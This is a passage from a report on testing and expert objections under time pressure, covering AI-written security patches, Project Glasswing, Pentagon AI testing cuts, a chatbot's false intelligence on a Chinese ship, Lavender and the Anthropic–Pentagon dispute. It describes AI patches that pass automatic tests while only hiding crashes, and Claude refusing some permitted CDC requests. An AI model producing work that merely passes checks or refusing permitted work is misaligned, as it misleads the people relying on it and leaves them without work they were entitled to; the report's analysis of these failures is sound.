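The company also gave customers more control over when and where they receive these updates, and hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code. The staged rollout is probably the most valuable change, because it limits the damage from faults that nobody has thought to test for. The first group has to be small, though, since even one per cent of the affected machines would have been about 85,000 computers.

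Lack of time does not explain the outage, because the mismatch was in the software for about five months and CrowdStrike wrote the automatic count on the day of the crash. The company does not describe the update as a response to an attack in progress, and releasing updates at that speed was routine. The outage is therefore only indirect evidence of how people decide in an acute crisis.

An AI model did not cause the outage. CrowdStrike's engineers write the rules and an automated process delivers them. The company says the rules are separate from its AI detection models. Those models are part of the full sensor version, so they went through the slower, more thorough tests.

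Some of the lessons still apply to AI. A supplier can avoid the tests meant for code by calling a change "configuration", and could do the same with new model weights or a reworded prompt. An automatic checker gives little protection if it shares a mistaken assumption with what it checks, which is a particular risk when one AI model reviews another's work.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

If an AI system could write a good patch within an hour, defenders would spend less time exposed. The largest public test of this idea was the AI Cyber Challenge, organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In the August 2025 final, systems built by seven teams worked for about 143 hours without human help. They searched real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws.

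DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11. In *SoK*, a study of the final, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) counted 25 real flaws found and 12 patched. The finalists found 83 more flaws in real software during a follow-up programme that ended in March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

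DARPA gives the average cost as about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this figure covers any successful item, not just a patch, so it includes demonstrations that a flaw exists and verdicts on other people's bug reports. The teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. That is about $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched, although it includes the cost of finding the flaws and of seven teams duplicating each other's work.

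The scoring put far more weight on speed than an organisation installing the patches should. A patch submitted at the last minute earned half as many points as an immediate one, while a team with half its submissions wrong lost only 6% of its score on that challenge. Zhang and colleagues report that 83.8% of the winning team's patches were correct, as were 79.2% of the runner-up's. The figure was 31.7% for the third-placed team and 23.3% for another finalist, mostly because of bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges. This scoring is reasonable for a research contest, but a company that installs patches without reading them suffers all the harm from each bad one.

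The systems in second and third place also stopped working partway through, and the winner built much of its lead by continuing to run. An organisation that depends on such a system during an attack needs people who can take over if it fails.

### Patches that pass the tests

Some bad patches pass every automatic test. Zhang and colleagues had two simpler AI programs patch the contest's flaws. Both ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Automatic checks confirmed that a patch compiled, stopped the known attack and did not fail the patched software's functional tests. Two people then reviewed the patches that had passed, and judged 20 of 53 wrong for one AI program and 26 of 57 for the other.

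Some of these patches hid the crash without removing its cause, for example by limiting how often an endless loop could repeat. Others closed one route to the flaw but left another open, or changed the software's behaviour in ways the tests did not cover. The AI's work cost about $341 in total. The human review took two person-weeks, or roughly 45 minutes per patch, the same as the average time the finalists' systems took to submit one.

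Newer models made similar mistakes on difficult flaws. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on six serious flaws that became public between March and May 2026. Their employer, the security company 1Password, published the results for 6,080 patches in *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026).

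| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Closed the hole and left the program's other behaviour intact | 26.0% |
| Closed the hole but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the hole open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The share of clean patches rose to 31% when the models had only correct information about the flaw and the fix, and fell to 15% when they had wrong information about the cause or the direction of the fix. This matters because the first diagnosis during an attack may well be wrong. More than a third of the patches that closed the hole only blocked the known path to the dangerous code, so a different input might still reach it.

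The 26% figure does not predict results for ordinary patches, because all six flaws needed changes in several places, results varied widely between flaws, and some prompts contained deliberate errors. The models also graded the patches, and people reviewed the disagreements. 1Password acknowledges that its cost limits and default settings may have lowered the results, and more capable models may do better.

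Other studies also found that AI-written security patches are often flawed. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) found that 24.8% were fully correct. Most of the others kept the program largely working but left the vulnerability open. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that, on average, 72.3% of patches for flaws in applications built on language models passed only the security tests or only the functional tests. *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* (2025) found that Llama 3.3, an older open model, introduced nearly nine times as many new vulnerabilities as human developers did.

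These failures are harder to notice than the CrowdStrike crash. A staged rollout quickly reveals a patch that crashes machines, but a patch that fails to fix the flaw causes no symptoms until somebody exploits the flaw. That patch can be worse than none if staff record the flaw as fixed and stop watching for intrusions. Before relying on an AI-written patch, a defender needs to run the original attack and variations of it against the patched program, and have someone who knows the code read the change.

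Some useful checks take little time. One finalist in the AI Cyber Challenge, Shellphish, fuzzed each program for five minutes after patching it, and all its accepted patches were correct. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the strict filtering, but caution that the particular flaws Shellphish patched may also have helped.

### More flaws than people can check

Organisations probably face more of these decisions now, because AI has made flaws much easier to find. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that on CyberGym, an academic benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, language models found under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

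Project Glasswing shows that organisations can find flaws much faster than they fix them. Anthropic began giving partners access to its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026 so they could find flaws before attackers did. There were about 50 partners at first, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026). This is closer to a race than to an acute crisis, because the partners were preparing for attacks and not necessarily responding to one.

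Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a count that Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck made from Anthropic's public records of 2 November.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Findings | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Left after removing duplicates and withdrawn entries | 5,276 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
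| Marked fixed | 217 |

By this count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. Since September the ledger had gained 4,613 entries but only 15 fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that the ledger covers only open-source software. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix flaws in their own products without recording the fixes there, so the true number is probably higher. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) credits Anthropic with 442 officially numbered vulnerabilities so far, about 0.5% of the year's total, and lists only two that attackers are known to have exploited. Those figures imply a total of roughly 90,000 by early November.

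The main shortage is of people to check the findings. By October, staff at Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. The company has also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything, so those maintainers have to do the checking. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, examined 34 reports and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities. That is a small sample from one project, and Anthropic claims 94.2% of its findings are genuine.

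Maintainers with long backlogs have a reason to accept AI-written patches without reading them. But if attackers exploit only a small share of all flaws, as they have with those Anthropic is credited with finding, most patches can wait for proper tests. Rushing out a patch is worth the risk mainly when attackers are already exploiting the flaw or seem likely to soon. Maintainers cannot always tell in advance which flaws those are, and attackers can use AI to search the same code.

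### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the government's most sensitive systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) reports that AI companies had told the government of discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. These discoveries created pressure to deploy new cryptography faster, rather than AI systems.

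Delay is harmful even if nobody can yet use the discoveries. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications that they could decrypt later. The agency also warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

The replacement is also open to doubt. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes separate research, published by Anthropic the same week, that weakens the mathematics behind two of the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic said its method did not break them in practice, but it was now "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. An organisation that builds them permanently into its equipment might have to replace that equipment again. The NSA therefore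 put as much weight on being able to replace an algorithm as on its strength.

The NSA called for immediate action, but its detailed advice was less hurried. It told organisations to list the cryptography they use, identify equipment they cannot patch, and move web connections to approved settings. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) describes a "strange tension" in the advisory, whose six steps begin with an inventory. The NSA and two other US agencies also said that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". An existing rule already required new national security purchases to use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January.

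Britain's NCSC kept its existing timetable, under which the highest-priority systems should move by the end of 2030. According to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate threat, and added that the deadlines "aren't optional". The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, told organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up and recommended a "measured approach" for most others.

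The advice that Otto and Martin describe would not relax the tests for new cryptographic products. The agencies wanted organisations to start sooner and work faster, using methods that had already been through the normal approval process. The agencies could keep those standards because they did not expect anyone to exploit the discoveries widely in the near future. Their restraint is therefore weak evidence of what they would do if attackers were already reading protected messages.

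## How does war change the testing of military AI?

Delay in wartime can get soldiers killed, and an enemy may already be using weapons that the other side is still testing. But an AI that picks the wrong target can kill people within seconds, and withdrawing the system afterward cannot undo those deaths. The United States has traditionally required strict reviews in ordinary times and let a senior official waive them in an emergency. Since 2025 the Pentagon has cut its independent test office by about half and told staff to weigh risks as if the country were at war, whether or not it is.

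### The review of autonomous weapons

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The directive requires evidence that such a weapon performs reliably and effectively "under realistic conditions".

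Senior officials must also approve some of these weapons twice, before formal development and again before troops receive them, according to the defence journal War on the Rocks. Weapons that defend bases and ships are exempt, as are non-lethal systems, because other reviews already cover them. According to DefenseScoop (2023), the working group that advises the senior officials includes the independent test office, lawyers and the department's AI office. The testers can therefore raise technical objections but cannot veto a weapon on technical grounds.

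The Deputy Secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", though not the separate legal review. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers this waiver one of the directive's significant loopholes. But it has a defensible purpose. If an army's drones keep crashing because the enemy jams their radio links, it might reasonably field a drone that can finish an attack without its operator, even if that drone has been tested for only a few weeks.

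Nobody outside the Pentagon can tell how well the review works under pressure, because it may never have taken place. In 2019, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had needed it yet. The outlet reasoned that either no weapon had met the criteria or any that did had received a waiver. In February 2023, it was still unclear whether any weapon had gone through the review.

The directive also leaves out much of the AI that armies now use in war. Software that only recommends a target to a person generally does not need the senior review, because the person makes the decision. That exemption makes sense only if the person has the time and information to disagree with the software.

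### Cuts to the independent test office

The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) has overseen weapons testing for more than four decades. Operational testing determines whether a weapon will be useful in combat, not just whether it meets its technical specifications, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO. The office is independent of the armed services that want the weapons, so it can report bad results without harming a programme of its own.

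On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one leader. He said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons (Military Times, 2025). He also ended the office's authority to hire the contractors who had filled gaps in its expertise. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, former senior officials said the cut could speed up fielding, but at the risk of losing independent oversight.

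A year later, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its 2025 list. Staff told the auditors that they now had more programmes than they could handle, some in fields they did not know. They saw a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. When work under a support contract stopped, staff lost normal access to test data for about two months.

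Before the cut the office had about 1.8 programmes for each member of staff, and afterwards about 3.8, counting administrators. These figures support the findings that the office is too small, though people in an office that has been cut have an interest in saying so. The findings concern its capacity, not any weapon known to have failed.

Staff also worried that the armed services might use a faster purchasing route, the "middle tier of acquisition", to avoid some tests. GAO describes this route as a growing area. The services seem likely to use it more often for AI products than for ships or aircraft, because suppliers change software quickly.

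None of this was a response to an acute crisis, but it matters in one because the department cannot quickly replace testers who understand a type of weapon. Expertise lost before a war is missing throughout it, whereas a waiver can end when the fighting does.

### Wartime rules without a crisis

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum for the whole Department of War (2026). It calls for an "AI-first" force and describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". Suppliers must be able to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, and the department is to treat this as a primary criterion when buying AI.

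The memorandum lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where staff must eliminate "blockers". The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that Hegseth regarded testing rules as one of the obstacles. More charitably, the sentence could mean that he wanted staff to remove whatever slows testing down, such as a shortage of test sites.

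A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. It cannot waive the operational tests that the law requires for major weapons programmes, but most AI tools don't fall into that category. The board also appears able to waive Directive 3000.09, because it is department policy rather than statute, although the directive itself says that only the Deputy Secretary can grant waivers.

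The memorandum does not require the board to give written reasons, publish its waivers or set an end date. Civilian agencies must at least make a written finding for each system. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering sets up the board and receives monthly reports on how fast the main AI projects are moving. An official with that job has a strong reason to grant waivers.

Hegseth's most sweeping claim is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably a model does what its developers and users intend.

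Supporters have several good arguments. According to a CNN report excerpted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), American officials say the country must not fall behind in case it has to fight China. Newer models are often more reliable than the ones they replace, so holding one back for a year of tests may leave soldiers with a worse tool. The memorandum calls for continuous experiments in the field, with feedback "within days not years", and live use reveals problems that laboratory tests miss. Some of the rules it criticizes probably duplicate each other, and one of its remedies is for one part of the department to accept a security approval that another has granted.

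The main weakness of Hegseth's claim is that it covers every use. In terms of the earlier model, he has decided in advance that the expected benefit of early use exceeds the expected harm, whatever the system does. That is plausible for a program that drafts routine letters, which somebody can correct, but much less plausible for one that helps select targets, where a single mistake can be irreversible. The strategy covers both, from a chatbot for three million staff to AI agents that assist with everything up to "kill chain execution", the steps that end in an attack.

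In thirty days, a team running 100 independent trials a day could complete the 3,000 failure-free runs that the rule of three requires to show, with 95% confidence, that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Automated tests can run much faster. But somebody has to know the right answer to each test question, and the questions have to resemble the work that soldiers and analysts do. If the supplier releases a new model every few months, the team must repeat much of this work each time.

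The department also measures speed more carefully than accuracy. The memorandum requires monthly figures on "deployment velocity" and ranks projects by speed and impact. It also requires measures of use and "mission impact", which might pick up some errors, but it does not require error rates. A commander who delays a tool because it has not passed its tests would therefore look worse in the monthly reports than one who deploys it anyway. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may also lose funding.

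Hegseth told staff to approach risk "as if we were at war" and expected the race to last "for the foreseeable future". The memorandum therefore applies wartime rules to a continuing arms race, even without an acute crisis. By March the United States was at war with Iran. The rules served as preparation for that war, but they have no expiry clause and will apply just as fully after it ends.

### The Chinese ship

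In the spring of 2026, during the Iran war, an intelligence report circulating in the US military falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The error came from an AI chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the fullest account of how it happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot drew on both public information and classified intercepts, and its answer about the cargo was wrong. The analyst then had AI rewrite that answer in the usual format for intelligence reports. Readers were familiar with the format, which normally indicates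 a trained analyst's work, and apparently nothing in the report gave them reason to suspect otherwise.

The military prepared to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board it, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the planned start, officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation. One source said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

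The account comes from four unnamed people. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command did not immediately reply to the news agency AFP. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The remark about nearly starting a war is one person's judgment, and China might well have responded to a boarding with only a protest.

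It is also unclear which chatbot the analyst used, whether anyone had tested it on cargo records, and whether the January memorandum had anything to do with its use. Human analysts misread manifests too, so the more specific fault was that nobody checked the chatbot's conclusion before it became a formal report. CNN found that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

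Even an accurate chatbot would need such a check, because ships carrying nuclear weapons parts are even rarer than infected travellers at an airport. If one ship in 10,000 carries such parts, a chatbot that correctly flags that ship and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others produces about ten false alarms for each correct one.

A boarding takes time to organise, so officials had a chance to look at the report again. A missile strike based on the same report might not have given them that chance. The easiest safeguard would be to label any AI-generated finding and attach the original records, so that the next reader knows what to check. This would add only minutes, even in a war.

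### Lavender

The most widely reported wartime accuracy check comes from Israel. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner *Local Call* that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war, said Lavender scored people by how closely their data, such as communication patterns, resembled the data of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

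According to Abraham's sources, staff checked a random sample of several hundred of these people by hand about two weeks into the war. They judged that Lavender had classified 90% of them correctly, and the army then approved it for wide use. Officers no longer had to examine the raw intelligence behind each name. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

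A random sample of that size is a real test and can give a fairly precise estimate. If staff checked 300 people and found 270 correctly marked, the true share was probably between 86% and 93%. But if one person in ten was wrongly marked, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people with no link to a militant group. That error rate might be tolerable in a list of leads for further investigation, but it is far more serious when the list is used to choose people to bomb, as the army allegedly did.

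The 90% figure also applied only to the settings that staff had checked. One of Abraham's sources said that when the army used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, the system began to pick out police and civil defence workers. Lowering the threshold to get more names would have had a similar effect, so staff needed a new sample after each change. The check relied on Israeli intelligence to decide who was a member, and any mistakes in those records would have made Lavender look better or worse than it was. It measured only membership, but the harm from a strike also depends on who else is in the building.

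The army denied the central claim, telling *The Guardian* that it did not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to independently verify that each target met the requirements of international law.

Some other evidence is hard to reconcile with that denial. In February 2023, before the war, an officer who led AI work in the army's signals intelligence unit gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University about using machine learning to find previously unknown militants. In December 2024 *The Washington Post* reported, also largely from unnamed sources, that Lavender gave people a percentage score for how likely they were to be militants. According to the newspaper, the army had wanted two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a prediction, but reduced this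 to one at the start of the war. It also quoted a soldier who said that some poorly trained colleagues attacked people without confirming the predictions.

The two investigations agree that Lavender scored people and that human checks became weaker once the war began. They may have shared some sources, and neither outlet published the accuracy check, so the 90% figure remains an allegation. If the accounts are right, the system had been under development for years and the army had tested it, but in the emergency commanders required less human checking before acting on its output.

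### Can a supplier refuse?

A supplier knows things about its model that a commander does not, such as how it behaved in training and where it tends to fail. One supplier's attempt to act on that knowledge led to the largest legal dispute so far over military AI. The clearest account of the facts is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

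American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In July 2025 the defence department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic allowed military customers to use Claude for purposes including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but its terms always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

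In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". The January memorandum required similar wording in every AI contract within 180 days. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. The demand came months before the Iran war, so it arose from the department's general policy on suppliers.

Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons was based on a technical objection. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote to the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He said the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Tests could in principle settle this objection, and it would no longer apply if a later model proved reliable enough.

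The restriction on surveillance was mainly about rights. Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". Better software would not resolve that concern and could make it worse, since a more capable system can watch more people. Anthropic also had a smaller technical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

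A clause permitting all lawful uses resolves neither the objection about reliability nor the one about surveillance. Software can perform a lawful task badly, and the surveillance objection was that the law allows too much. The department could reply that it is responsible for judging reliability, and that Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests regardless of the contract. That argument is weaker now that the department has halved its test office and created a board that may be able to waive the directive.

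### The Pentagon's case

The department's main argument was about who should decide how the military uses AI. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power over" the department. There is a serious democratic argument for this position, because voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but have no say over a company's usage policy.

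*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, also raises a practical concern, the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system "reserves control over lawful military uses". An officer in the middle of an operation should not have to wonder whether the software will refuse. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a similar problem on a small scale in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to fix the problem.

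On the military version, however, the restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically, see directly how the department used the model, or stop an operation by switching Claude off. Its terms were therefore much weaker than a technical veto, which the people who want a deployment cannot override on their own. The department could also buy from another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to one.

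Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, the department would label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems. He also raised the possibility of obtaining Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods needed for national defence. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and told defence contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military.

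The formal decision followed on 3 March. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes from the appeal court's opinion.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. The district court in California heard the challenge to the wider bans and to the designation under section 3252, a military purchasing law. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under section 4713, part of a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing, because such cases go straight to that court.

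| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measures at issue | Section 3252 designation, ban across government, ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Section 4713 designation, excluding Claude from the department's systems |
| Was there a supply chain risk? | No | Yes, with "ample support" |
| Was the action constitutional? | No: retaliation for speech, and no fair chance to respond beforehand | Yes |
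| Result | For Anthropic on nearly all claims | For the department, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the department's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The department had first argued that Anthropic might have secret access to its model inside military systems. It later backed away from this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had criticised it in the press.

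Lin did not believe that officials feared sabotage. Days before calling Anthropic a danger, Hegseth had threatened to declare it essential to national security. Just after he called it a danger, the department was still trying to reach a contract and told the company "we are very close here". Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government, which the First Amendment forbids. She also held that the department had shown no urgency that excused acting before Anthropic could respond. Everyone agreed that the department was free to choose another supplier, so Lin ruled against the penalties but not against its decision to stop buying Claude.

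The D.C. Circuit gave much more weight to the war. In April the same three judges had refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them comparing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing the supply of vital AI "during an active military conflict". In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Hegseth had stayed within the 2018 law and the Constitution, and that weighing the risks of new technology was part of his job.

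The wording of the two laws probably explains some of the disagreement. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and it is hard to call an American company in an open contract dispute an adversary. Section 4713 concerns the same risk from "any person". But the courts also disagreed about the Constitution and about how far judges should defer to the department, and the different wording cannot explain that.

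Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had been on the panel that refused the suspension in April, dissented in September. She disagreed with the majority about whether Anthropic met the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says she argued that it did, but that was the majority's view, so the summary almost certainly omits a "not" by mistake.

The majority's approach makes it risky for a supplier to object during a war. If a company's refusal to permit a use can count as evidence that its product is a security risk, the department can respond to a technical objection by excluding the company, without testing whether the objection is correct. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it could lose hundreds of millions of dollars or more in contracts. A smaller supplier with the same doubts about its model might keep them to itself, and the military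 would lose a warning it could have checked.

On the other hand, a court is badly placed to decide during a war which software an army can depend on. A judge who wrongly forces the department to keep a supplier could endanger troops, whereas the company can recover some of its losses later. This argument best supports removing Claude from systems that soldiers rely on, but it does little to justify banning contractors from using Claude for non-military work, one of the measures that Lin found unlawful.

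The D.C. Circuit's ruling left the section 4713 designation in force despite Anthropic's win in California. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that he failed to provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, particularly when the judges in the majority have stressed that the country is at war.

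## What happened when experts objected during public emergencies?

The courts in the Anthropic case are ruling on how the government treated a supplier that refused, not on whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Older disputes are more useful for judging whether the experts were right, because their outcomes are known. None of the five cases below involved a machine-learning system, so they are only indirect evidence about AI, but they show how people treat objections under pressure. Two concern simpler algorithms, England's 2020 exam grades and Britain's first contact-tracing app, and the others concern a rocket, a drug and vaccines.

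### A test for a documented override

After a disaster, someone usually says that the experts had warned of it. A case counts here as a documented override only if it meets five conditions:

- a record made at the time shows the objection;
- the objection makes a specific technical claim;
- the person who made the decision knew of it;
- that person decided against it;
- the outcome is known.

A record from the time matters because people who know the outcome may remember their doubts as stronger than they were. The objection must make a specific claim because general unease can't be proven false. Decision-makers must also have known about the objection, since failing to receive a warning is a different problem from overriding one and needs a different remedy.

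Even a perfect set of such cases would exaggerate how often objectors are right. Suppose managers override 200 objections, and 20 of those objections turn out to be correct. Inquiries investigate the 20 disasters that follow, so their reports include only correct objections, even though 90% of the overridden objections were wrong. Objections that managers heeded are also hard to find, because the accidents they may have prevented never happened.

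### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised against launching in the cold. The pressure to launch came from the schedule, not an acute crisis, since waiting for a warmer day would have harmed nobody.

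The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the teleconference from testimony. The forecast for launch time was 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), in January 1985, when gas blew past the main seals and turned the grease behind them jet black. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, explained that a cold O-ring is harder and moves into place more slowly. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F.

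Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, were not persuaded. Someone pointed out that gas had also escaped on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the damage on the cold flight was much worse, but when asked to quantify the risk, he said he didn't have the data.

The engineers' charts did not compare the damaged flights with those that had come back undamaged. The inquiry, known as the Rogers Commission, later made that comparison. All four flights with O-rings at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest is about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the dividing line was chosen from the same data, and no flight had been anywhere near 26°F. Still, the engineers could have made a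 much stronger case from past flights alone.

They also faced an impossible demand. Contractors normally had to show that their equipment was ready to fly, but that evening, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that five of the joints did not fail on the fatal flight, so an engineer who claimed to prove that the joints would fail would have been wrong about most of them. At most, anyone could have shown a serious risk of failure, and by the usual standard that should have been enough to stop the launch.

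Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to recommend launching, and one of them, Joe Kilminster, read out the new recommendation. When NASA's Stanley Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, nobody spoke. Boisjoly said later that no one had polled the engineers.

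Thiokol could in effect have stopped the launch. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the company's first recommendation but would not launch against it. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management changed its position to accommodate a major customer. Mason testified that the remarks from Marshall had made little difference to him.

Managers at Thiokol and Marshall heard the objection to launching Challenger and went ahead. Boisjoly had already warned of "losing a flight" in a memo reproduced by the Online Ethics Center. But NASA's shuttle programme manager, its head of space flight and the launch director all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known. The three also did not know that Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, had waived a formal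 restriction over the O-rings for six flights in a row. In their case, communication had failed, and NASA tried to correct this in its later reforms.

### England's exam grades

When the pandemic closed England's schools in March 2020, pupils could not sit their GCSEs, taken at about 16, or their A-levels, which decide most university places. In a written statement to MPs that September, the exams regulator, Ofqual (2020), apologised for the distress that followed. Its staff had foreseen much of the difficulty.

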